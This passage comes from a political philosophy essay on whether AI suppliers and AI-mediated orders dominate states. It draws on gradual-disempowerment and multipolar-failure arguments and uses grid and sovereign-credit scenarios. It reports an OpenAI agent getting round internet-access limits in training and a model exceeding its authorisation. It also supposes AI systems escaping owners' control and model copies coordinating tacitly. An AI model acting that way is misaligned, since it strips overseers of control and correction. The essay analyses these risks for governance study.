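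The large suppliers also sell products meant to make their customers more independent. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can give a country more control over its data, its computing and how it uses models, but that they also keep the buyer "structurally dependent" on the seller for the long term (quoted in CIO Dive). In Lovett's terms, such a product may make the supplier's power less arbitrary while making it harder for the buyer to leave. These effects could cancel out, and a buyer would have to check the contract to know whether they do.

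A government may have good reasons to accept this dependence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that states can seek sovereignty over some parts of the technology while relying on foreigners for others, and that countries behind the frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly. A health minister who can save lives with a foreign system this year would need a very good reason to wait five years for a domestic one. Republican theorists can agree with her decision and still say that it leaves her country exposed to the supplier's power.

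The European Union has tried to gain some control over its suppliers rather than stop using them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order changes. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers a reason to follow published rules in their treatment of European users, and few developers would want to lose so large a market. But the powers mainly help the Commission keep a bad model out of Europe. They would not have brought Fable 5 back in June, because the Commission can't order a company to provide a service that the company's own government has forbidden. A small country that copied the European law would have even less influence over developers, because they would lose less by leaving.

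### Dependence without a master

Almost every country relies on foreign suppliers for something it badly needs, such as medicines, fertiliser or aircraft parts. If this were enough for domination, the charge against AI suppliers would mean little, because it would apply to many other suppliers too. Norway would not be dominated by its fertiliser suppliers, for example, because it could switch between several companies in different countries, and none of them could dictate how it votes at the United Nations.

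Mutual dependence can also reduce domination, though it doesn't always produce equality. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. American chip companies need its machines and ASML needs American components, so each country could do serious harm to the other's industry. But when Washington pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced machines out of China, the Dutch agreed. This would be evidence of domination only if they agreed because they thought a quarrel would hurt them more than the United States, and they may instead have shared the American concern.

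A country without a company like ASML could try to protect itself by contract. It might rent a frontier model on terms that require a year's notice before any cut-off, allow it to keep a copy of the weights if the supplier leaves, and send disputes to arbitrators in a third country. The country would still depend heavily on the supplier, but the supplier could no longer do as it pleased. The contract would be less useful against the supplier's government, which has not signed it. If that government banned the export of the weights, the supplier would probably pay damages rather than break the law at home.

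## An AI-mediated order that nobody controls

In an AI-mediated order, AI systems do much of the work of finance, administration, security and communication among states. A government might have dozens of suppliers to choose from, none with much power over it, and still find that it no longer decides things it used to decide. It also might not know whom to bargain with, as it would if it rented its AI systems from one foreign company. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, describes this sort of gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, rather than by one agent in a single decisive event.

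### From competition to lost control

Two works on AI risk supply most of the premises for an argument that an AI-mediated order nobody controls could dominate whole peoples, although neither is about republican freedom. The argument runs that states adopt AI because their rivals do, and soon would lose too much by giving it up. Their future then depends on a great many AI systems acting at once, and no government or company can change the result alone, so peoples lose control of their common affairs.

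*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. People influence these institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the paper gives more weight to the institutions' need for people's work. A state that relies on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. It also relies on police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did this work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself.

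The nearest precedent they offer is the oil state, whose government needs less from its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it was one long before it found any.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition will push states to adopt AI even if they can see the danger. A country that kept people in charge of its defence or its economic planning might fall behind one that didn't. They also mention that, even without rivals, rulers may prefer AI systems to human officials, because AI systems that the government can control don't take bribes or build up a following of their own. A ruler who automates the civil service for this reason does so without being forced.

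Leaving an AI-mediated order becomes harder as people lose the skills they would need to do without it. Firms and students stop investing in work they expect AI to take over, sometimes before AI can do it. A ministry that dismissed its tax inspectors ten years ago can't simply call them back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that firms will find it profitable to use AI systems whose work nobody has verified. Without shared means of verification and proper liability for mistakes, it predicts that the market will drift towards "fundamentally hollowed-out human control". It says this is not inevitable, since people could also use AI to practise skills they no longer learn on the job.

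The idea that no one can change the result alone comes from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step, and even if someone interferes with a step. Critch gives the example of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, explains that the concept applies where roles, such as buyer and seller, account for the outcome better than the particular people or firms who fill them.

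Critch's main example is a story he calls the Production Web. Companies buy software that does their managers' work, and companies that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They flood the world with cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm, but eventually they use up resources that people need to live. Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to avoid being left behind. The ending stays the same because companies compete to produce more in every version. In one version, some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance, much as Northland and Southland cut their taxes.

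A process can be robust without dominating anyone. The friend who stopped at the shop window could eat somewhere else and lose only an evening's company. So the argument needs both Critch's premise and the premise about what people lose by leaving.

The argument also needs the premise that states and peoples have no workable way to change the result even jointly. It is not enough that no party can change the result alone, since no single voter can change a tax law, yet the citizens of a well-run democracy control their taxes together. If the premise is true, states and peoples have lost control of their common affairs. Showing that something dominates them takes a further argument, because a people can also lose control of its harvest to a drought, which does not dominate them.

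Pettit's theory of vertical domination, in which a government dominates its citizens, already covers some of what Kulveit and his colleagues describe. They argue that even if governments taxed AI companies to support everyone who had lost work, citizens would depend on the government's payments while the government would no longer depend on their labour.

They also describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or even get richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces and what their governments do. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing in many places but who still have little influence within the surrounding states. Anyone who thinks freedom is the absence of interference may find little to object to in this outcome. It should worry republicans more, because it resembles the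 life of a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone, although in this case it may be impossible to find the master.

### Software in the warehouse

Warehouses where software does supervisors' work are a small-scale precedent for such an order. In 2019 *The Verge* published documents in which an Amazon lawyer described how the company tracked its warehouse workers' productivity. The company's software generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. Amazon had dismissed about 300 workers at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in just over a year.

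Suppose such software sets each month's target at the average pace of the month before, and every worker aims 2 per cent above the target to be safe. The target then rises by 2 per cent a month, from 100 items an hour in January to about 127 a year later. No manager chose that number, and each worker was only trying to keep her job. Replacing any of them would make no difference, so this is the kind of process Critch has in mind.

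But the firm can still change the formula, so Pettit could call the firm the dominator even if nobody there foresaw the formula's effects. Someone may therefore be in charge of an outcome that nobody planned.

If every warehouse uses similar software, a worker who leaves will face a similar target elsewhere. Competition also constrains the firm, which may lose orders if it lets its workers slow down. A legislature can help by setting the same rules for competing firms. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse operators to tell workers their quotas, and has forbidden quotas that leave no time for breaks. The law covers all large warehouses in the state, so none of them loses business to another by obeying it. Countries that compete with one another have no legislature above them to pass such a law.

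### How strong the pressure is

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He says that in their account people stand by while they lose control, whereas in the past people have organised against technologies that threatened them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine breakers were.

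Jedlička's examples show that people will probably resist, but not that they will succeed. He grants that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and his colleagues could also answer that AI would help governments predict and suppress unrest, though Jedlička thinks they assume this too readily. The screenwriters are a better example for him because studios still needed them and they could stop work. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, people will have this sort of leverage only as long as employers need them.

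Jedlička also doubts that every country would lose control in the same way. The European Union has more job protection and stricter AI rules than the United States, and China's ruling party closely controls the country's companies. These differences are a good reason not to expect a uniform result, but they are a weaker objection to the argument about competition, because they allow companies to move from strict countries to lax ones.

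*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that we can leave much of the problem until later. A gradual process gives people time to understand it, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone were about to lose everything, they would have an enormous incentive to prevent it. But the ministers of Northland and Southland both wanted to keep their taxes at 30 per cent, and wanting this wasn't enough. The point about time is stronger, because AI advisers might help governments draft agreements and check that others are keeping them. It applies less well to relative disempowerment, since people who are getting richer may see no emergency.

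Whether governments hand important decisions to AI also depends on how much growth they would lose by keeping officials in charge. If two countries start with economies of the same size, and one hands over these decisions and grows by 5 per cent a year while the other keeps officials in charge and grows by 4.8 per cent, the second economy will be about 9 per cent smaller after fifty years. Few governments would hand over their courts or their army to avoid that. If the second country grows by only 3 per cent, its economy will be less than two-fifths the size of its rival's, and it may have to do what the rival wants. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to suffer "a significant competitive disadvantage", but that phrase could describe either case.

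In war, a much smaller disadvantage might be decisive. Critch imagines two countries that each set an AI system to detect an attack and retaliate immediately with full force. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, officials monitor the systems but have orders to retaliate whenever the system signals an attack, so the result is the same. A person who has to approve every such response adds very little control, so governments that keep officials "in the loop" may have given up more control than it appears.

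### Whether developers can stop

Critch counts a race among AI companies to lower their safety standards as another agent-agnostic process, because a company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. He also mentions research showing that competition has sometimes raised standards or left them at an intermediate level. If the race to the bottom left developers no choice, appealing to anyone at these companies would be pointless.

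In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge not to continue developing its models without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic presents itself as unusually cautious, so its decision is good evidence that competition makes such pledges hard to keep.

OpenAI's conduct later that year suggests the opposite. The Press Trust of India reported that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses in which they operate other software. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*,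 reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI evidently could stop, at least for a while, without waiting for its rivals. But it had begun to release another leading model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, so a short pause may have done it little harm. Releasing a model that exceeded its authority could also have driven away customers and invited lawsuits. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that a company can pause when it is well ahead. A developer that stopped for long enough to lose its lead would be a better test.

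Anthropic's decision doesn't prove that it had no choice either. Like Thompson's factory owner, it could have accepted lower profits or a smaller market share. Its stated reason may also be partly self-fulfilling. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if every developer believes the others will never pause, each has a reason not to pause, and the belief comes true.

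Competition seems to have made it harder for developers to be cautious, but not impossible. That weakens the claim that nobody controls the direction of AI, but it does not necessarily make anyone else freer. The more discretion a few developers have, the easier it is to argue that they dominate the people and states that depend on them.

### Five ways to lose control of a power grid

Suppose AI systems balance the electricity grid of a small country. When power is short, they decide within seconds which towns to cut off. Parliament passes a law requiring an official to approve each decision, but the law fails. The implications of the theories depend on why it fails.

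In one version, a single foreign company supplies the grid's software and could switch it off at any time. No other product would work. The company refuses to add an approval step, and the energy minister doesn't dare to insist.

In another, three companies could each do the job. All three have refused such requests from other countries, each expects the others to go on refusing, and everyone in the business knows it.

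Or there may be forty suppliers from many countries, each with a small share of the market. The small country could change supplier within a week, but none offers an approval step, because a supplier that did would lose more customers than it gained. The suppliers' home states wrote the industry's technical standards, and small countries have no vote on them. The standards suit large grids, which have enough spare power for an official to safely take a minute to decide.

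Now suppose there are still forty suppliers, but the arrangement gives no state, including their home states, an advantage over the others. There are no official standards. The home states passed the same law but abandoned it because factories moved to wherever electricity was cheaper.

Finally, suppose every country runs its own copy of an open-weight model, so suppliers no longer matter. Each country's grid has an AI agent that follows its government's instructions and buys and sells power many times a second. Which towns lose power depends on how all the agents respond to one another, which nobody designed or can predict. A country that makes its agent wait for an official misses trades it needs and has more blackouts. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, already treats failures in the interaction between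 agents separately from failures in governing them.

These cases are invented, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from each theory and not judgements that the theorists have made.

| Why the law fails | Pettit and Lovett | Gädeke | Young | Laborde and Ronzoni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier refuses | Domination, because the company can cut the country off at will | Domination if laws and other states' conduct sustain the company's power | Domination, because the people have no say | Domination, because the company has unchecked power over the state |
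| Three suppliers refuse in concert | Domination by a latent team | Domination on the same condition | Domination, for the same reason | Domination by the three together |
| None of forty suppliers offers the step, and the standards favour their home states | No domination by suppliers, because none can decide the outcome | Systemic domination, because the rules regularly favour some states | Domination on her 1990 definition, and structural injustice if it threatens people with deprivation | Possible background injustice, but no clear dominator |
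| None of forty suppliers offers the step, and all states are equally bound | No domination, but a problem that states share | No domination among states, but possibly within them | Domination on her 1990 definition, but no structural injustice among states | Possible background injustice, because states need common rules |
| Countries' AI agents interact and nobody steers them | No domination, unless one agent or a group of them can decide the outcome | Systemic domination only if the pattern favours some people over others | Domination on her 1990 definition if states could regulate the trading together | Possible background injustice, but no dominator |

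Pettit and Lovett judge a country with three suppliers differently from one with forty, because three suppliers, unlike forty, could agree to cut the country off over an unrelated matter, such as a vote at the United Nations. The residents of a town without power might not notice any difference. The distinction matters, but its practical value depends on the market staying competitive. If the forty suppliers merged into four, the country could come under someone's power without having done anything. Pettit would call this potential domination and would want laws to prevent such mergers.

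He would also look more closely at the standards. If the home states wrote them through a body that could rewrite them at will, he might say that this body dominates, even though no supplier does. The domination is most clearly structural where the standards grew out of years of practice in large countries and nobody has the authority to change them.

Gädeke asks whom these standards favour. In her account, a group becomes vulnerable because other people attach a lower standing to some marker it has. The marker can be local. In a school, liking *Star Wars* can be enough if the other pupils and the staff go along with the bullying. For a state, the marker might be a small grid or a lack of its own data centres. She also thinks systemic domination probably matters much more in today's interdependent world than it did in ancient Rome, though it hasn't replaced domination by particular people.

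Young's 1990 definition counts every row as domination, because in every version the people of the small country have no part in the decisions that determine whether they have electricity. This fits the residents' experience better than a theory that calls them dominated by three suppliers but not by forty. But the definition gives us no way to say that a country at the mercy of one company is worse off than a country that shares a problem with all its neighbours.

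Ronzoni's idea of background injustice may be the most useful one for the last two rows, because it doesn't require a dominator. Laborde and Ronzoni can reserve the word "domination" for the supplier or suppliers with the power to refuse. But their approach addresses standing less fully, which Gädeke thinks the small country lacks when other states write the standards.

### When everyone is equally subject

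On Gädeke's account, the small country stops being dominated when the suppliers' home states lose their advantage, even though it has no more control over its grid than before. It seems odd that a people could stop being dominated because others had lost as much control as it had.

She can reply that this isn't odd if domination is about standing. A queue that only foreigners have to join marks them as inferior, but one that everyone has to join doesn't, though it may waste a lot of time. If all states are equally bound, a small country's minister can talk to a large country's minister as an equal, and neither can change the rules as a favour to the other. They are a little like the two gunslingers, who have no superior even though they are in a lot of danger.

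Her treatment of language makes this reply harder to accept. She says that language usually favours nobody, and that every speaker helps to interpret and change its rules, and so acts as what Gädeke calls a "normative authority". A grid that binds all states equally also favours nobody, but its rules are not open to anyone's influence. If domination wrongs people by taking away their standing as normative authorities, everyone on that grid seems to have been wronged in this way.

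Gädeke could say that people can suffer this loss together without being dominated, which keeps her theory intact but leaves the loss without a name. Or she could drop the condition that somebody else must gain power. That would bring her close to Young's early definition and to Roberts's claim that the market dominates owners as well as workers. It would also bring back the problem of counting too many things as domination, because nobody has much say over traffic jams or fashions either. To avoid this, she could count only rules that govern important matters and that people could make together but don't. This would include electricity but not clothing fashions.

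This question may rarely need an answer, because complete equality is unlikely. Even if states are equally bound, the people within them may not be. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of entrepreneurs, employees and service firms who earn their living from the AI industry and defend it against people who have lost their jobs or their independence. If ministers listen to this bloc before anyone else, Gädeke can find systemic domination within each country, much as she could between nurses and the owners of mobile capital.

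### When the dominator is a machine

If every state loses power and no state gains it, the AI systems themselves may have gained it. Whether there is then a dominator after all depends on whether these systems can be agents. Christian List, Pettit's co-author on group agents, argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that some AI systems, like some companies, can be goal-directed agents that are not human. He tentatively concludes that some of both might even count as morally responsible.

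Other philosophers disagree that such systems could dominate. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm may reduce domination, partly because algorithms have no will. But they make an exception for algorithms that transmit the will of their creators. If a bank uses such an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, the bank can still dominate its customers unless they have some control over its officials. Hamilton agrees that this exception matters and thinks people need ways to hold both algorithms and their developers to account.

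The argument that algorithms have no will is convincing for a formula that scores loan applications, but less so for an AI agent that pursues a goal for weeks, changes its plans when they fail, and keeps track of what people are doing. Such a system seems to meet Pettit's definition of an agent, because it reliably pursues a goal and represents its circumstances. The definition doesn't require an agent to be conscious or to have chosen its own goal.

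This definition applies to the systems within the order but not to the order as a whole. Critch's processes, like agents, reliably lead to the same result in varying circumstances. But a river also reliably reaches the sea, and it isn't an agent because it has no representation of the sea that guides it there. Similarly, the records and plans of the companies in the Production Web contain many representations, but none of where the web as a whole is going. Critch notes that one could define agents broadly enough to include such processes, but he thinks this would cause more confusion than it is worth.

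Even if each AI system is an agent, the order may still have no dominator. On the grid where AI agents trade electricity, no single agent can decide which towns lose supply. Together they are a multitude, like the investors who sold the indebted state's bonds. The order would have a dominator if one agent became so important that its decisions determined the others', or if the agents could act as a group. Acting as a group might be unusually easy for copies of the same model. Lovett and Pettit's two neighbours could not attack the jogger because neither knew what the other wanted, but copies of one model may be able to predict one another well enough to become a latent team without exchanging a message.

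An AI system that could cut off a town would dominate it only if the system were also free to choose whether to do so and knew that it had this power. If its owner can correct it or turn it off, the owner has at least a share of the power and may be the real dominator. The system becomes a dominator in its own right only to the extent that its owner has lost control of it.

Gädeke has more trouble with this possibility. In her theory, a dominator's power depends on peripheral agents, the people whose conduct upholds it. This could well describe AI systems at first. Engineers would maintain the data centres, customers would keep buying the services, and police officers would enforce the software's decisions. People would then be subject to machines because of what other people did, and those other people could stop doing it.

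But she explicitly sets aside the possibility of a deity or an alien powerful enough to rule without any human support. She thinks of status, and therefore of domination, as a practice among human beings. This limit was reasonable for her purposes, since no human being could have such power. It matters more here because Kulveit and his colleagues describe a future in which AI systems do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, and governments hardly need people. If those systems also escaped their owners' control, they would be much like the alien.

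Pettit could easily say that such systems dominated people, provided they were agents. Gädeke could extend her theory by treating AI systems as participants in social practices, whose voices might count for more or less than a person's. Or she could say that rule by a being that needs nothing from anyone is closer to pure violence than to domination, since she already holds that the state of nature is not a case of domination if we imagine it as mere violence. But violence would be a strange description of relative disempowerment, where the machines might keep everyone comfortable and never threaten anybody.

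## Contesting power that has no single holder

A government that has lost control of its power grid or borrowing costs may care more about how to object than about whether to call the situation domination. Republican theorists developed their idea of contestation for employers, courts and governments, which make identifiable decisions and can be made to explain them.

### What a complaint needs

When an American bank refuses someone a loan, the law entitles her to the specific reasons. Suppose the bank cites an unpaid bill that she has in fact paid. She can dispute the record with the credit bureau that supplied it, which normally has 30 days to investigate, and she can sue if the bureau ignores her. Her complaint can succeed because there is a decision to complain about, a firm that has to answer for it, a forum that will hear her, and a court that can compel the firm to act.

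Governments usually have no power to compel the agencies that rate their credit. In August 2011, Standard & Poor's told the US Treasury that it was about to lower the country's rating. Treasury officials found an error of about $2 trillion in the agency's figures. The agency corrected the error but still lowered the rating that evening. This independence has some value, since investors would have little use for a rating that governments could overrule. A fair procedure might therefore require an agency to hear the government and correct factual errors, but leave the judgement to the agency. European law partly does this by requiring agencies to show a government its new rating at least one working day before publishing it.

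Now suppose no agency is involved. Sixty lenders supply equal shares of a small country's loans, and each uses its own AI system to set the interest rate. The country pays 6 per cent and has to borrow $4 billion this year. Its parliament is debating a bill to raise teachers' pay, which would cost $50 million a year. A tax in a separate bill would cover the cost, but the lenders' systems fail to connect the two bills, and each raises its rate by one percentage point. Higher interest payments make a default more likely, so each system also adds half a point for every point the average rate goes up. The rate rises by another half a point, then a quarter, and so on until it settles at 8 per cent. This costs the country an extra $80 million a year, and the government drops the bill.

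The finance minister has good grounds for complaint, but nobody decided that her country should pay 8 per cent. Each lender's system made a mistake that added one percentage point, and the systems' responses to one another added a second. If she persuades one lender to correct its mistake, that lender will still ask for about 7 per cent, because the country is paying all the others 8 per cent. The lenders have their headquarters in a dozen countries, and no court or regulator has authority over them all. She can't compel even one of them to explain itself, since the laws that help the loan applicant don't give governments the same rights. The EU's AI Act also classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not systems that assess governments.

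People can still object to an outcome that nobody decided on. Nobody decides that there will be a traffic jam, for example, but drivers can complain about the speed limits or the lack of a bypass. The minister could complain about the rules that lenders' systems follow, or about the lack of such rules. But while the drivers' council can build a bypass, nobody can make rules for all sixty lenders.

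### An authority over the lenders

Suppose a treaty created a credit office that could inspect any lender's system, order the lender to correct mistakes, and fine it for refusing. The minister could then bring one complaint against all sixty lenders. If they all corrected the mistake about the tax, the rate would return to 6 per cent.

Some theorists would build much more extensive institutions. Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* examines whether a democratic world state is feasible and desirable, and the republican theorist José Luis Martí has defended a global republic with highly decentralised powers.

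In *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, Ronzoni (2017) says republicans should want global institutions to avoid concentrating too much power, bring informal and unequal power under control, and encourage citizens to be active and vigilant. She argues that these three aims often conflict.

The credit office would control the lenders' informal power, but it would also concentrate power. No single lender could decide what the country paid, whereas the office could affect every government's borrowing costs. Whoever controlled its appointments would have power over all those governments. The treaty could divide the office's powers, as James Madison recommended for the United States, so that one body wrote the rules, another investigated lenders and a third heard appeals. But then lenders could play these bodies off against one another, and a teacher in the small country would find it harder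 to tell who was responsible for her lost pay rise.

Keeping power close to citizens causes a different problem. Rousseau favoured small republics partly because their citizens could meaningfully govern themselves, but a small country's citizens may follow every budget vote closely and still have no control over foreign lenders.

Ronzoni doesn't rank the three aims, though she accepts that one may deserve priority in particular circumstances. She thinks republicans have to balance them case by case, and that they can't decide from the ideal of non-domination alone whether to prefer a world of states, a cosmopolitan order or something else.

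A new authority strong enough to govern the credit system may also be strong enough to dominate the states that depend on it, which is the main difficulty with creating one. Republicans have the same worry about the state, which elections, courts and protest restrain fairly well in some countries. A world body would be harder to restrain, because voters would be much further from its officials, and a country that couldn't bear its decisions would have nowhere else to borrow.

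Limiting the office to correcting factual mistakes would make it hard to abuse, and the office could still have saved the teachers' pay rise. But suppose the systems had accounted for the tax and raised their rates anyway, because in their data countries that raise public pay default more often. The office would then have no factual mistake to correct. To help the minister, it would need the power to decide what lenders may count as a risk, which is much more dangerous to give to anyone.

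Ronzoni sees a modest case for small steps, because people can reverse those that turn out badly. States could set up a tribunal that heard only complaints about factual mistakes and closed after five years unless they renewed it. This seems sensible, although five years is a long time if finance ministries are meanwhile losing the staff who could tell whether a credit assessment is wrong.

### Rules that states make together

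In her article on solidarity, Ronzoni proposes giving power back to states through joint rules. She takes her model from debates about the European Union, where the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis uses the word "demoicracy" for a union of peoples "who govern together, but not as one". The peoples in such a union make joint rules only to protect one another's freedom. They might agree to control the movement of capital, for example, or to set a minimum tax. They would leave most other decisions to their own parliaments.

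The joint institutions have to be strong enough to protect states from domination without taking over the powers states normally have. Ronzoni thinks citizens could not monitor a distant world government or a sprawling system with many levels. Of the several proposals for improving the EU, one would add a chamber of members of national parliaments, and another would have the national parliaments take the main decisions together.

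In the credit case, forty borrowing countries could agree to borrow only from lenders whose systems explain every rate increase and wait thirty days before reacting to a bill that a parliament is still debating. The minister could use that time to tell the lenders about the tax. If only her country insisted on these terms, it would probably pay more, because lenders could easily do without its business. Doing without forty countries would be harder, though lenders could still buy more bonds from rich countries. Each parliament could still decide what to pay its teachers, and voters would know it was responsible if it decided badly.

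The rules would be much more effective if the lenders' home countries enforced them too. English or New York law governs most of the bonds that poorer countries sell abroad, so two legislatures could do a great deal. In 2010 the British Parliament limited how much commercial creditors could recover through British courts from some of the world's poorest countries. The law helped these debtors without requiring a global authority, but their protection depends on the goodwill of a foreign parliament in which they have no vote and which could repeal the law at any time. In a union of the kind Ronzoni has in mind, the debtors would help to make the rule.

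Such a union needs people in each country to support it. Ronzoni thinks they might, because the solidarity she has in mind is more like a strike than charity. Workers on strike act together to solve a problem they share. She cites a 2017 survey that asked EU citizens whether the union was most like a common home, an apartment building, a courtyard or a sinking ship. The apartment building was the most popular answer by a decent margin. People in an apartment building have their own homes but share problems with the building that they can only solve together.

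She finds another precedent in the republican patriots of nineteenth-century Europe. Each wanted a republic in their own country, but they helped one another because they all faced the same system of monarchies. She suggests that parties in different countries could campaign on the same promise today, such as a global minimum tax, and that unions could coordinate their strikes. She notes that right-wing populists who want to restore national sovereignty already coordinate across borders rather successfully.

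These examples are encouraging but don't quite fit the credit case. Many of the patriots' risings failed, most famously in 1848. Solidarity among borrowers may also be fragile, since a government might get cheaper loans by leaving the union, just as a state may attract factories by cutting its taxes. Above all, the lenders' home countries don't share the borrowers' problem. Savers there may even gain from the higher interest rates, so an appeal to a common fate gives them little reason to join. Ronzoni's proposal is therefore more promising for tax competition, which costs rich and poor governments alike, than for credit.

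### Who should do something about it

Young's social connection model is meant to help identify who should start campaigning for reforms like these. It holds that everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. The model suits the credit case, in which sixty lenders made the same honest mistake and people can usually change the process only by acting together.

Young gives people four things to consider when they decide what to do: their power over the process, the privilege it gives them, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, which is greater if they already belong to an organisation that can act.

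A bank whose methods other lenders copy has a good deal of power over how AI systems assess governments. Savers in rich countries are privileged, because their pensions earn the extra interest and most of them could manage on slightly less. The country's teachers have the strongest interest in change, and Young thinks victims like them share the responsibility. If the teachers have a union, they also have collective ability, as do the trustees of a large pension fund. The union could ask the trustees to find out how the lenders they invest in assess governments, which a single teacher or saver could not easily do.

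Campaigners have achieved a lot this way. In the late 1990s, churches, charities and unions in many countries joined Jubilee 2000, a campaign to cancel poor countries' debts. In 1999 the leaders of the G8, a group of powerful governments, agreed to a large increase in debt relief. But neither the courts nor the campaigners could have forced them to, and the debtor countries still had to wait for their creditors to decide. Spreading responsibility can create pressure where there is no forum, but it does not by itself give anyone the power that contestation requires.

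A saver who accepts Young's model may still not know what to do. *What is My Role in Changing the System?* proposes, more specifically, that people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as employer, colleague or citizen. It describes these roles as the place where structures meet individual action. For instance, an analyst at one of the lenders could check whether the lender's AI system accounts for taxes in separate bills.

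Marin argues in *Structural Responsibility* that people's actions can transform social structures because those structures give the actions their social meaning. She rejects the idea that structures mainly prevent people from changing them, so that change has to come from outside. If the analyst refuses to approve the system, her refusal has force only because the lender's own rules require her approval. This gives people inside a structure a good reason not to despair, but the argument depends on people still filling the important roles. If the lender lets one AI system approve changes to another, no analyst is in a position to refuse.

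In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke argues that Young's model takes too little account of power among the people fighting domination. She makes the same objection to models that assign responsibility to whoever caused an injustice or whoever can best remedy it. All of these models risk reproducing domination in the name of justice. Suppose the most powerful bank takes its responsibility seriously and writes a code for assessing governments fairly, which the other lenders adopt. The small country may get a better interest rate, but it will depend more than ever on that bank.

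Gädeke assigns political responsibility to dominators, dominated people and peripheral agents, because they all help to reproduce a structure by occupying positions in it. They should acknowledge these positions and try to undermine them, since simply using a position tends to reaffirm it. The bank could let a panel it does not appoint rule on complaints against it. Pension trustees could refuse to invest in lenders that reject the panel. The finance minister could publish the lenders' assessments and compare them with those that other borrowers received, instead of quietly dropping any bill that might upset the lenders.

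This is a lot to expect of the minister. If she annoys the lenders, her country may have to find another $80 million next year, so it seems fairer to expect her to take that risk with other borrowers than alone. Gädeke's advice to the bank is easier to defend. It also answers whether the powerful should use their power for good or give some of it up, a question that Young's emphasis on power leaves open.

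Young and Gädeke also disagree about bystanders. On Young's model, a country that neither lends to foreign governments nor borrows from them has no responsibility to change a process it takes no part in. That is hard to accept if the country has excellent auditors who could find the mistake about the tax in an afternoon. Gädeke holds that bystanders have a limited responsibility to support people who are struggling against domination.

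### Several bodies with partial reach

Macdonald, in *Antipower, Agency, and the Republican Case for Global Institutional Pluralism*, would start with the organisations that already exist. On her account, people need powerful organisations to pursue shared goals, such as physical security. She calls the power of these organisations "public power". The danger is that they stop pursuing those goals, and people who once took part in them become merely subject to them. "Antipower", a word she revives from one of Pettit's early essays, is the work of groups that prevent this by finding out what people want and making the powerful take notice. Democratic publics do this best, but unions, campaign groups and even rival interest groups can do some of it.

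Macdonald thinks states are no longer the only bodies with public power. Corporations and large charities also have it, so they should have public responsibilities and be accountable for how they carry them out. Since many separate bodies exercise public power over overlapping groups of people, she expects the groups that check them to be separate and overlapping too. She doubts anyone knows enough to redesign these institutions from a blueprint. Groups can act together only if their members have things like a common language, money and ways of communicating, and institutions cannot create most of these from nothing. She therefore compares creating institutions to cultivating a plant rather than designing a building.

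The credit case shows why partial measures can be worthwhile. Suppose a pension regulator in one country, a stock exchange in another and a lenders' association in a third, together covering half of the sixty lenders, each forbid their lenders to let their AI systems react to other lenders' increases. All the systems still make the mistake about the tax, but the average rate rises by one and a third points instead of two, and the country pays about $53 million extra instead of $80 million. A higher interest bill does make a default more likely, as the lenders might object, but they create that risk together, and each would lose little by ignoring it if the others did too.

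None of the three bodies has authority over all the lenders, so none could easily dominate the borrowers. The arrangement therefore avoids the main danger of a single credit office. But Ronzoni's worry about sprawling systems applies here, because vigilance is harder when the minister has to find out which body covers which lender and each might tell her to try another.

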